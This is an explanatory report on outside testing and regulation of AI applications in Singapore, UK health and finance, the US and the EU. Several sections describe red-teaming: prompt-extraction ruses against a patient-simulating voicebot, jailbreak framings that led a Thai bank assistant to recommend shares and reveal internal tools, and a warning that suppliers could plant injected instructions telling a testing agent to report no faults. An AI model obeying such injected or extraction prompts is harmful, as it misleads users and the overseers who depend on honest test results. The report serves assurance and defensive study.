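Changi General Hospital took part again with a different application and tester. Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about their hospital group's guidelines on diagnosis, treatment and drug doses. The hospital also has staff who evaluate such chatbots for safety and hallucination, according to SingHealth Duke-NUS's *Srinath Sridharan*, so the outside test added to its own evaluations.

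The new chatbot is probably harder to test than the colonoscopy summariser. The summariser always produces the same eight facts and a recommendation, which a script can check, while a doctor can ask the chatbot anything. Having a doctor read the answer is also a limited safeguard, because a junior doctor looking up a dose may not know enough to notice that it is wrong.

### A simulated patient

Another medical case gives a more detailed example of a test and retest. Nanyang Technological University's medical school has a voicebot that plays a patient so that students can practise taking a medical history. AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* describes how Knovel Engineering tested whether the voicebot stayed in character.

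Knovel's testers played the doctor and suggested that the patient took vitamins, to see whether the bot would agree to something not in its script. They watched for details that changed unprompted, such as a patient who first said they had quit smoking 15 years ago and later said 20. They also tried to extract the bot's hidden instructions by announcing that the simulation was over or claiming to be from the quality assurance team.

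The school then made changes and Knovel repeated the tests. The bot was better at resisting attempts to override its instructions, but its handling of English and Chinese was less stable. If Knovel had retested only the faults the school had tried to fix, it would have reported an improvement and missed the new problem.

Knovel also asked 29 clinical questions in a warm, a neutral and a curt voice, and found that tone made no difference to how the bot behaved. The Foundation treats this as a lack of realism, since a real patient would react to a doctor who shouts. But Knovel was also using tone to test for bias, and in a bias test an even response is a good result. The school's worry about bias was that the bot might understand some accents and speech patterns less well than others. Varying the tone does not test that, so a buyer who read only that Knovel had "tested for bias" could easily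 assume that the test had covered accents and speech patterns.

The work took Knovel 30 days because people tested many of the combinations by hand. The school spent about a week discussing the requirements and improving the bot.

### Attacks in four kinds of Thai and English

KBTG, the technology arm of the Thai bank KASIKORNBANK, has an assistant called Jingjai that answers employees' questions about insurance and benefits. Staff write to it in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, or Thai spelled with Latin letters. The testing firm Vulcan combined 11 threats with 29 attack techniques, which gave 319 test cases for each of these four ways of writing and 1,276 in total. Native speakers wrote prompts in Latin-letter Thai. Three of the threats were specific to Thailand: insults to the monarchy, the border dispute with Cambodia, and prejudice about where people live or how well off they are.

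AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* reports that attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than attacks in English. It does not give the rates and notes that the sample was limited. If about one attack in ten succeeded, and the two sets of 319 attacks were independent samples, chance could easily produce a gap of up to five percentage points. The reported difference may therefore be due to chance.

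Vulcan found that attacks in Thai written in Latin letters succeeded less often because the assistant did not understand the prompts well enough to comply with them. Vulcan's preliminary check of the assistant's language ability was meant to rule this out, but it must have been too easy. A better model might understand these prompts and so be easier to attack. Testers should therefore report how well an application answers ordinary questions in each language alongside the success rate of attacks.

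The individual failures are stronger evidence than the comparison between languages, since one successful attack is enough to prove a weakness. Jingjai is not supposed to give recommendations, but it named particular shares when asked in Thai to write a fortune-cookie message that included the best shares to buy. When asked in Thai written in Latin letters how it worked, it began to describe its retrieval settings and internal tools. It handled the monarchy and the border dispute well but showed prejudice against people from rural areas. Vulcan and KBTG would probably have missed this prejudice if they had tested only for well-known sensitive topics.

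The test was also quick, taking a Vulcan team of fewer than three people about two weeks. KBTG did not have to supply data or review the test cases, but two of its experts spent about four weeks on the project during and after Vulcan's work.

### A hiring agent

The test of Savos, a recruitment product from the Singapore company impress.ai, required much more work from the client. One part of Savos scores CVs, another applies a recruiter's own criteria, and a third interviews candidates by chat with no human in the loop. Asenion, the tester, could reach the chat interviewer only by logging in as a user, and each reply depended on the conversation so far. Both companies had to write extra code to run and restart interviews at scale.

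AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* reports that the work took impress.ai about 100 hours and Asenion about 120, with weekly meetings over four months. That is more than twice the usual effort in the pilot. The main lesson for the developers was to design a product from the start so that outsiders can test it. A buyer could encourage this by asking for a testing interface in the contract.

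When attacking the interviewer, Asenion stopped testing a risk as soon as one attack succeeded, because it considered one success enough to rate the risk as high. If none succeeded, it continued until it had 95% confidence that the failure rate was no more than 1%, which takes about 300 attacks. Stopping early saves effort but reveals little about how common the weakness is. It would help the client to know at least whether the successful attack was the fifth or the 250th. The summary of the same case study gives a margin of error of plus or minus 2%, which is a weaker claim because it would allow a failure rate of up to 2% if no attack succeeded.

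The concern with the scoring features was bias. There was little historical data, so Asenion drew on a library of 50,000 synthetic CVs and compared results by race, by sex and by the two combined, using the method that New York City requires for hiring tools. It then made another set whose demographic mix matched Singapore's population. A realistic mix helps show how many applicants a bias would affect, but it includes few CVs from small groups. In a sample of 1,000, a group that makes up 3% of the population would have only 30 CVs, too few to detect anything but a large bias, so it was sensible to use both kinds of sample.

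### The missing scores

The accounts of the voicebot, Jingjai and Savos contain no overall pass rates, and the Savos case study does not give the bias ratios. The colonoscopy summariser's accuracy scores are confidential. The pilot's main report gives no scores for any of the 17 applications and no count of the participants who published their own. IMDA and the Foundation chose not to ask for the results. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, but it means the organisers' lessons depend on what participants chose to tell them. Outsiders can learn how to design a test from these cases, but not how often such applications fail.

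Everyone involved also volunteered, and some had commercial reasons to do so. *Savos featured in AI Verify Foundation's Global AI Assurance case studies* (2026), impress.ai's own account, describes the test as the kind of scrutiny that large customers increasingly expect. Companies that doubt their products are less likely to volunteer. Volunteers are also more willing to write code and answer questions, so testing a reluctant deployer could take longer than these cases suggest.

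The trials had no comparison group, such as similar applications that only their owners had tested, so it is unclear how many of the faults a competent in-house team would have found. Two of the pilot's applications had two testers each, but the firms seem to have divided the work, so their results probably can't show whether different firms reach the same verdict. At Changi Airport, for example, PRISM Eval did the red-teaming while Guardrails AI simulated ordinary travellers. Participants asked for standards under which two testers would get the same result on the same system, and for accreditation of testing firms.

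The trials are good evidence that outside firms can find real faults in a few weeks, but they are weak evidence that users end up safer, because neither the pilot's report nor the three detailed case studies count failures in use after the tests. The voicebot's retest comes closest to such a count, but it used the tester's own questions rather than students' real sessions. IMDA could fill some of this gap with little effort by asking each deployer, six months after the test, what had gone wrong and whether the test had covered it.

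### The agents sandbox with Google

Google and three Singapore agencies (IMDA, GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency) ran a separate trial of AI agents for about four months from August 2025. These were "computer-use" agents, which operate a screen much as a person does. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026), published on 20 May, summarises the three uses the partners tried. It names no outside tester, and Google has a commercial interest in agents, so the trial was not independent assurance.

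In one use case, an agent guided people through applications for social assistance. The agency says the agent could do this and might reduce the need for helplines and in-person support. The summary gives no figures for how many applications were correct. It recommends that a person approve higher-risk actions in advance and says that reversible actions may need only a later review.

The other two uses are more directly relevant to assurance because the agents did the testing. One agent checked government websites and correctly identified faults the team had planted, including inactive pages, filler text and wrong addresses. Another tested chatbots for safety in several languages and formats. The agency calls this reliable at large scale, though "not entirely error free". Planted faults show whether an agent can find problems, but an assurer would also need to know how often it reports problems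 that do not exist.

The participants found that agents working from screenshots might need other techniques on pages dense with information. They also identified indirect prompt injection as the most prominent security risk. This risk also matters for testing, since a supplier could hide instructions in a product for the testing agent to report no faults.

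## What have trials in health care and finance found?

In Singapore's pilot, the firm that tested an application could not be the one that had built or deployed it. British regulators have run trials under looser rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has a sandbox called the AI Airlock, where makers of medical AI test their own products with the agency's advice. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) lets financial firms try AI on real customers with help from an outside specialist.

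### The AI Airlock

MHRA set up the AI Airlock to find out where rules written for devices that do not change are a poor fit for AI. The pilot ran from spring 2024 to March 2025. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), 40 products applied, five entered and four finished. Lenus Stratify, which predicts the needs of patients with chronic lung disease, dropped out; FMAI Hub's *AI Airlock* lists it in the original line-up. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the second phase ran until March 2026 and took seven products from 51 applications.

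| Phase | Product | What it does | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | AutoImpression (Philips) | Summarises radiology reports | Can artificial reports serve as test data? |
| Pilot | SmartGuideline (AutoMedica) | Answers medical questions from national guidelines | Does looking up sources prevent invented answers? |
| Pilot | OncoFlow | Supports cancer care | What explanations do different users need? |
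| Pilot | FAMOS (Newton's Tree) | Monitors AI tools in hospitals | Does live monitoring reveal problems early? |
| 2 | TORTUS | Writes clinical notes from consultations | When does note-taking become clinical advice? |
| 2 | Nu and Aegis (Numan) | Support and monitor people losing weight | When does a wellness product become a medical device? |
| 2 | Safe Summarisation (NHS England) | Summarises patients' records at discharge | How should its owner monitor and update it? |
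| 2 | Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye disease | How can a maker monitor AI with very few patients? |
| 2 | DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by urgency | How can monitoring reveal bias between skin tones? |
| 2 | PANProfiler Colorectal (Panakeia) | Reads slides of bowel tumours | Which metrics suit it, and which updates need review? |
| 2 | Octopath | Reads tissue slides for cancer | How should testers score AI that finds more than pathologists do? |

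The Airlock tests products in three settings. In a simulation, experts discuss scenarios in a workshop. In a virtual test, the product runs on controlled data. In a "real-world" test, it runs where clinicians would use it, but nobody uses its output to treat patients. Only TORTUS, Safe Summarisation and PANProfiler went beyond the workshop in the second phase, so the findings on the other four products rest mainly on expert discussion.

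MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) explains that the agency helped to frame the questions and advised on methods, while the participating developers carried out every virtual and real-world test and analysed the results. In the pilot, MHRA also expected developers to pay for their own studies. An outside research agency, Woodnewton, evaluated how well the second phase was run, but not the products.

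### What the developers measured

The pilot's clearest result came from AutoMedica. On 436 medical questions, SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations, while a baseline model produced 23. The improvement is large, but zero hallucinations in 436 questions is still consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.7%.

Philips had a language model write 4,000 artificial radiology reports, then assessed them with human reviewers and automated methods that included an LLM judge. The MHRA was concerned that one model checking another might reinforce its errors instead of catching them, and concluded that such checks need independent standards. The FAMOS test covered 180 reports at two hospitals. At one hospital, the monitoring detected a pattern of clinicians relying too heavily on the AI, partly because of tiredness and time pressure.

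The tests of TORTUS show in the most detail how laboratory results can differ from results in use. TORTUS listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Its maker certifies it as a device in the lowest risk class, without an outside assessor. The company tested two safeguards. The Shell checks each piece of the draft against the transcript and removes or rewrites anything the transcript doesn't support. The Context Guardrail screens extra text that clinicians type in, and is meant to block instructions such as a request to add a likely diagnosis and a treatment plan.

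The company switched each safeguard on and off, first on about 490 mostly simulated consultations and then in the background on real ones. The Shell worked in both settings. The Context Guardrail reduced out-of-scope content in the simulated consultations, where testers had planted many instructions to produce it, but made no significant difference in real use, because clinicians hardly ever tried to manipulate the system. The guardrail may still be useful, since an average over ordinary consultations cannot show how well it stops a rare attack. But a company that tuned its product only on planted attacks could easily miss faults that arise in ordinary use.

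The size of the problem depends on the unit. In real consultations, the Shell cut out-of-scope content from 2.9% to 1.3% of the pieces of text in a note. Counting whole notes, MHRA reports signs of such content in about 39% without active safeguards and 20% with them. The two sets of figures agree if a typical note has about 17 pieces and the faults are independent:

1 − 0.971¹⁷ ≈ 0.39 and 1 − 0.987¹⁷ ≈ 0.20

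A clinician signs the whole note, so the second set is the more useful one for a hospital.

The company also reported that the consultation supported 98.9% of the text in real notes. This figure measures precision, but the case study does not report completeness. A safeguard that deletes text can raise precision while removing true information, such as an allergy mentioned once in passing. An outside tester would probably have insisted on both figures.

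### What the regulator concluded

MHRA's main conclusion is that testing before launch is essential but cannot reproduce real use, so a maker should plan monitoring when it designs the product. The plan should set out the assumptions about users and data behind the tests, and how the maker will find out if those assumptions fail.

It also concluded that human review can weaken over time, because people check less carefully once a tool has been right for months and the remaining errors become harder to catch. MHRA suggests watching indirect signs, such as how long clinicians spend on a draft and how much they edit it. The second-phase evidence that review weakens is mostly the opinion of workshop participants. FAMOS observed over-reliance directly, but only at one hospital.

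A third finding is that statistical tests alone are not enough to set the thresholds that trigger action, because they can detect changes that don't matter to patients and miss changes that do. Suppose a summariser produces 100,000 summaries a month and its rate of trivial wording faults rises from 1.0% to 1.1%. The owner could detect that change even if it left no patient worse off. But a clinic that sees 40 patients a year with a rare eye disease would expect two wrong results at an error rate of 5% and four at 10%, which is too few to tell that doubling from chance. MHRA wants makers to justify thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds.

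Octopath detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and molecular staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real. Using the pathologists' readings as the answer key would therefore count those correct detections as false alarms.

Safe Summarisation links monitoring to updates through a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists in advance the changes NHS England may make and the evidence each one needs. The measures used to monitor the live tool, including its hallucination rate and completeness, also determine whether a new prompt or model can be introduced, and a change that misses the threshold is blocked. The work confirmed that an LLM judge is not enough on its own for these checks. Draft regulations published in 2026 would give such plans a legal basis, but only for devices that an outside body assesses, which excludes self-certified products like TORTUS.

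Participants liked the programme but most consistently asked for it to produce clearer guidance. The technical experts also thought testing should last six to twelve months instead of about five.

### Testing a chest X-ray system on local images

A hospital can learn something about a product from the Airlock, but little about how the product will perform on the hospital's own patients. *Evaluating the Performance & Robustness of an AI System for Chest X-ray*, by the testing firm Resaro, describes an independent test meant to answer that question. A prospective user, a health care organisation in Singapore, paid Resaro to test another company's commercial system for reading chest X-rays. The system first sorts images into normal and abnormal, then picks out the abnormal ones that need urgent attention.

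A supplier tests its system on particular patients and machines, so the system may be less accurate at a hospital with older patients, different diseases or scanners that produce slightly different images, even if the supplier's test was sound. Resaro therefore tested the system on images from the Singapore facilities involved and compared it with experienced radiologists. The mix of conditions in the sample differed from that in the population, so Resaro reweighted the results to match. Reweighting relies on an assumption about how common each condition is, which Resaro says its client should check again as more hospitals adopt the system. It also cannot correct for a type of machine that is missing from the sample.

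Resaro tested robustness by degrading images with faults that medical professionals had confirmed were typical of chest X-rays. This method is efficient because the answer is already known. If the system finds a shadow on the lung in a clean image but misses it after a program blurs the same image, the blur caused the miss. Testers can only degrade an image so far, because with enough blur a radiologist would miss the shadow too, and the original answer would no longer be a fair standard. The system performed well overall but was more sensitive to certain kinds of faults, so the hospital can filter out images with those faults and send them to a person.

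The system's performance differed between age groups but not between sexes. Resaro recommended further study, because something other than age might explain the difference.

### Setting the threshold

A system of this kind typically gives each image a score, and the hospital decides how high the score must be before it flags the image as abnormal. Lowering the threshold catches more disease and raises more false alarms. Resaro studied this trade-off for its client but published no performance figures, so the numbers here are invented. Take 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 are abnormal:

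| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 70% | 2 | 270 |
| Medium | 90% | 90% | 10 | 90 |
| High | 75% | 98% | 25 | 18 |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low finds eight more patients but adds 180 false alarms. If a radiologist needs three minutes to dismiss each false alarm, that is nine hours of work, or a little over an hour for each extra patient found. Lowering it from high to medium takes much less work per extra patient, about 15 minutes, because it finds 15 more patients and adds only 72 false alarms.

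Whether the low threshold is worth using depends on what happens to the images that the system does not flag. If a radiologist reads them all by the end of the day, a missed case is delayed by some hours, and the medium threshold may be fine. If nobody reads them, a cancer could go untreated. The second step, which separates urgent cases from the rest, needs its own threshold because delaying an urgent case does more harm.

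With the same thresholds, a larger share of flags are false alarms where abnormalities are rarer. At a clinic where only 10 of 1,000 people have an abnormality, the medium threshold would find nine of them and raise 99 false alarms. About one flag in twelve would be real, compared with one in two at the hospital. Local testing also needs enough abnormal images, because the 90% sensitivity is based on only the 100 abnormal images among the 1,000.

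Resaro says that the evaluation built clinical confidence and that comparison with radiologists showed the system was feasible, but it gives no figures, so readers cannot check these claims.

### The American plan for a network of laboratories

A small hospital may be unable to commission a test like Resaro's. To address this, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American non-profit whose members include large hospital groups and technology companies, proposed a nationwide network of laboratories that would test health AI for everyone. Their proposal appeared in a medical journal at the end of 2023.

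CHAI planned for the laboratories to evaluate a model before deployment, while a hospital introduced it, and afterwards. CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* promised common standards, diverse data and publicly available results. The coalition's chief executive, Brian Anderson, spoke of about 30 laboratories across the country's regions and populations, and said at least 32 companies were interested in taking part.

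The first objection was conflicts of interest. University hospitals were likely to host the laboratories, but one that developed its own AI would be examining a rival's product and perhaps its trade secrets. Critics, including the investment firm a16z, said that representatives of Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic had too much influence in CHAI and could use the laboratories to keep start-ups out of the market. Republican members of Congress raised a similar worry about small businesses in June 2024. That October, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, about 80 people from member organisations were still discussing how laboratories would disclose conflicts, who would pay for testing and how poorer hospitals would get the results. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

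Anderson now calls the idea a misstep, and dates its collapse to early 2025. One of the country's richest hospitals had told him that overseeing a handful of AI models already cost it millions of dollars a year. He concluded that hospitals wanted help monitoring the tools they had more than help testing tools before buying them. That hurt the plan because thirty laboratories could test a product once and share the result with thousands of hospitals, but each hospital has to monitor its own use, so a central laboratory saves it much less.

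CHAI turned to "assurance resource providers", companies that it vetted and recommended. BeeKeeper AI came closest to the original idea. It tests heart failure algorithms from different suppliers on patient data from two medical schools, inside a secure system. Most of the other providers instead sell software that helps hospitals manage their AI. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*, Anderson described the change as mainly a change of name. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* still credited CHAI with two certified laboratories.

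The original plan was to make results public, but CHAI's *Assurance Resource Providers* makes publication optional and requires the provider's report to meet parameters approved by the model's developer. A developer who can influence the criteria and withhold the result keeps much of the control that an independent laboratory was supposed to remove.

In October 2025, two senior US health officials publicly rejected CHAI as a would-be regulator, and Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI. Anderson had, by his own account, dropped the laboratories months earlier, so this probably did not end them, but it made a revival with government support unlikely. In February 2026, CHAI was rebranding the scheme again, as a "Partner Program", and one provider said CHAI had told companies to stop calling themselves certified. Several organisations now offer competing certificates for health AI instead. The American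 Heart Association is also working with the company Dandelion Health on a laboratory for heart-related AI, which is similar to CHAI's original concept but much smaller.

### Experiments and live tests in British finance

The FCA separates early experiments from tests on customers. Its Supercharged Sandbox is for firms in what the FCA calls the "discovery and experiment phase", when they are still finding out whether an idea works. AI Live Testing is for firms with a mature prototype that they intend to launch soon, according to the FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026). Retail Banker International (2026) reports that its trials involve real customers in a controlled market setting.

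The difference matters for the same reason as in the TORTUS tests. A bank can use an experiment with invented customers to check whether its assistant gives correct answers, but it needs a live test to learn whether real customers understand the answers, ask the questions the bank expected, or act on a suggestion meant as general information.

The first group started in October 2025 and consisted of Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. Mortgage Soup's *FCA begins live testing programme to guide safe use of AI* reports that their uses included resolving debts, financial advice, spending decisions and complaints. The second group started in April 2026 with Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, UBS and Scottish Widows again. FCA (2026) lists uses such as investment support, explaining credit scores, detecting money laundering,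 checking customers' identities, and agents that make payments.

The firms do the testing, with support from the FCA and its technical partner Advai, the London firm that ran test attacks on a scam-checking service in Singapore's pilot. Because the FCA's programme provides Advai, a testing specialist, a bank does not have to find its own adviser. But an adviser who helps a firm design its test and monitoring is less independent than one who only checks the result afterwards.

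Few findings have been published so far. When the FCA set up live testing, it promised an evaluation (FCA, 2025), which is due in the first quarter of 2027. In October 2026 it published *AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026), a collection of good and poor practice. The collection draws on both AI programmes, ordinary supervision and talks with industry, so it is not an evaluation of either programme. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), it is meant to help firms apply existing rules to AI. O'Hanlon (2026) reports that the FCA also uses it to warn of "overreliance" on AI providers.

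Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect enforcement over failings that the FCA has detected at more than 200 financial companies. Live testing has involved only 14 firms, so that total mostly reflects the reach of ordinary supervision rather than what the trials have found.

### Why the two sectors test differently

MHRA regulates a product through its maker, while the FCA regulates the firm that uses the product. The Airlock therefore works mostly with developers, and a hospital must still check how a device performs on its own patients. The FCA's live testing works with banks and insurers, which know their customers but may get the model from a supplier. This may be why the FCA warns about reliance on suppliers, while MHRA's reports focus on whether a product stays within its stated purpose.

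Finance also allows trials to come closer to real people than health care does. The FCA's trials reach customers, whereas no output in the Airlock affected a patient's care. A plausible reason is that a bank can often reverse a wrong payment or compensate a customer for bad advice, but a hospital cannot undo the harm from a missed cancer. This explanation fits complaints better than pensions, where a customer may not discover a bad decision for twenty years.

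The same delay makes financial advice hard to score. A tester can check whether the advice followed the rules and suited what the customer had disclosed, but has to wait to see how the customer fared. The quality of an investment suggestion depends on the customer's circumstances, and its result also depends on the market. In contrast, an expert panel or a laboratory test can usually establish what an X-ray or a tissue slide contains, with exceptions such as Octopath's extra cells and Eye2Gene's rare diseases.

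Finally, the regulators publish different things. The MHRA wants to write new guidance for medical AI and has released long case studies of named products, including error rates reported by the makers. The FCA has said it will avoid extra rules for AI and has so far published only lessons pooled from many firms. A hospital considering TORTUS can therefore read how often its notes went out of scope and question the method, while a bank considering an assistant like those in live testing has no comparable figures.

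## Where does the law require independent assessment, and has it worked?

The organisations in the Singaporean and British trials all volunteered. A law can also reach companies that don't want to be assessed, as long as they can't decide for themselves that it doesn't apply to them. The European Union's AI Act requires an outside assessor for only a few kinds of system, and those rules do not apply until December 2027. New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get independent audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. Few employers have published an audit, and it is hard to tell from the published ones whether the tools discriminate.

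### Who assesses a high-risk system in the EU

The AI Act, passed in 2024, puts most of its requirements on *high-risk* systems. The provider (the company that sells the system under its own name) must meet standards of risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. It must also complete a conformity assessment before selling the system. For some systems a *notified body* has to do this, meaning an outside assessor that an EU member state has designated for the work. A provider can work out whether it needs one as follows:

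1. If the AI is a product, or a safety component of one, under any of eleven EU laws on goods such as medical devices, lifts and toys, it is high-risk when that law calls for outside assessment of the product. The provider follows the procedure in that law, which then covers the AI requirements too.
2. Otherwise, the provider checks the Act's list of sensitive uses. These fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration and justice. A system with no listed use needs no conformity assessment.
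3. If the use is listed, the provider may still conclude that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts documents before a person reads them. It must write down its reasons and register the system. A system that profiles people cannot have this exemption.
4. If the system is high-risk and belongs to any listed area except biometrics, the provider assesses it alone.
5. If it is a high-risk biometric system, such as one that picks out faces in a crowd or infers emotions, the provider may assess it alone only if it has fully applied *harmonised standards*, which are European standards that the Commission has recognised as a way to meet the law. (Specifications issued by the Commission itself can take their place.) Otherwise the provider needs a notified body.

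A provider that assesses its own system checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. A notified body makes these checks independently. It can examine the training and test data, run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and get access to the trained model as a last resort.

A company could therefore sell a hiring agent like Savos in the EU without outside assessment, even though hiring is on the list. The same applies to a credit-scoring tool. The hospital chatbot is harder to classify because its status would depend on what its maker intends it to do. It would not need outside assessment if it only gave directions around the hospital, but it could if it gave advice on blood thinners, because EU medical device law normally requires a notified body to assess software that informs treatment decisions.

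For products, the Act mostly adds AI checks to existing inspections. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that a manufacturer need not choose outside assessment merely because its product contains high-risk AI. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own goods if they follow harmonised standards. Manufacturers whose products contain high-risk AI keep that option only if they also follow harmonised standards or Commission specifications covering all the AI requirements.

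The amendments also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of outside assessments when one company developed both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. The Commission must delegate these assessments to notified bodies, which the provider pays. This will probably affect mainly biometric systems, since biometrics is the only listed use that can require a notified body.

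### When the rules start, and who is ready

No provider has to complete an AI Act assessment yet. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, instead of August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for products, instead of August 2027. Until then, medical devices and other products still need whatever outside assessment existing product laws require.

Many older systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. A company that sells the first unit of a face-recognition system in November 2027 could therefore sell identical copies for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

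The European Union postponed the rules because technical standards and the national arrangements for conformity assessment were late. The shortage of standards matters most for biometrics, where a provider without harmonised standards to follow has to use a notified body. EN 18286 would not be enough on its own, because it covers only quality management. A standard also doesn't count as harmonised until the EU publishes its reference in the Official Journal.

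Notified bodies need time to prepare too. BSI's temporary Dutch accreditation supports an application to become a notified body, but designation is a separate decision by a member state. To avoid a gap, the amendments let bodies that already assess medical devices and similar products check the AI requirements if their existing approval shows they meet certain rules on independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Commission lists designated bodies in an online register, NANDO.

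### Testing on real people

The AI Act lets providers test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before it goes on the market. A national authority must first approve the provider's test plan, though 30 days without a reply can count as approval. A test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The provider must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

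Until July 2026, this option covered only listed uses. The amendments extended it to products such as medical devices, and member states may now set up similar schemes for AI in cars, aircraft and machinery. Each member state must also have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, either alone or jointly with other states, and sandboxes can include real-world tests.

Real-world tests under the AI Act resemble the FCA's live testing more than the AI Airlock, because the system's outputs can affect the people taking part. The provider runs the test, alone or with deployers, and the authority supervises. The Act does not require an independent party to choose the cases or score the results, so passing such a test does not mean that an outsider tested the system.

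Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The amended AI Act treats these audits, and the platforms' own risk assessments, as the starting point for assessing AI built into these services. The audits examine whether a company meets its duties under the Digital Services Act, a much broader question than how well one AI feature works.

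### What New York requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), the city passed the law in December 2021 and the rule implementing it took effect on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have had an independent auditor carry out a bias audit of it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

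The central figure in the audit is the *impact ratio*, which the auditor calculates for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 30 of 150 women (20%). Dividing each rate by the higher one gives a ratio of 1 for men and 0.67 for women (0.20 ÷ 0.30). Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb US federal agencies have long used, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, so the women's ratio would fail.

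Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. The employer in this example could publish its ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under other discrimination law. Local Law 144 also does not require a confidence interval. Here the 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.98, so the tool might disadvantage women severely or hardly at all.

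When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide bias among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the published audit gives both groups a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the women's ratio for getting an interview is 5% ÷ 15%, or 0.33.

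### Why a missing audit proves little

Five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers for the required documents. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 employers (about 5%) had posted an audit and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice to candidates.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 the law covered, so these figures are not compliance rates. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that ranks candidates purely by a tool's score therefore needs an audit, but one that gives the same tool's score and an interview equal weight does not, even if the tool is biased.

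The employer makes this judgment itself and does not have to tell anyone. When the students found no audit, the employer might have had no such tool, decided that the law did not cover its tool, never heard of the law, commissioned an audit and kept it private, or posted one somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell from the missing audit whether the employer broke the law.

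Employers also have reasons not to publish an audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit with a low ratio might help someone bring one. A cautious lawyer could well advise an employer to give the tool less weight or to risk the fine.

In the early results, 96% of the 386 impact ratios that the team collected were above 0.8. Employers with worse ratios may have been less willing to publish them, so the figure cannot be taken as typical of hiring tools.

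### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined the audits themselves in a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024, which contained 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier 96% because each audit contains many ratios. The 386 ratios in the first study came from 13 reports, or about 30 each. If 4% of ratios were low and scattered at random, about 70% of such reports would contain at least one. Some low ratios are also due to chance, particularly in small groups. Neither percentage therefore shows what share of the tools discriminate.

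Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and several audits lacked this information for most applicants. To see how much this could affect the results, Gerchick and colleagues calculated each group's ratio as if all the unidentified applicants belonged to that group, first assuming that none of them were selected and then that all were.

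For example, suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 42 of 150 women, so the women's ratio is 0.93, well above 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would fall to 42 out of 200 and their ratio to 0.70. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.53. When the researchers did the same calculation for the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though they accept that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty in audits that some employers present as proof of fairness.

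An audit may also include little data from the employer that posts it. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer posting the audit. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to use results from the same analysis of tools sold by HireVue. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but employers set different cut-off scores, and a tool that is fair at one cut-off may be unfair at another.

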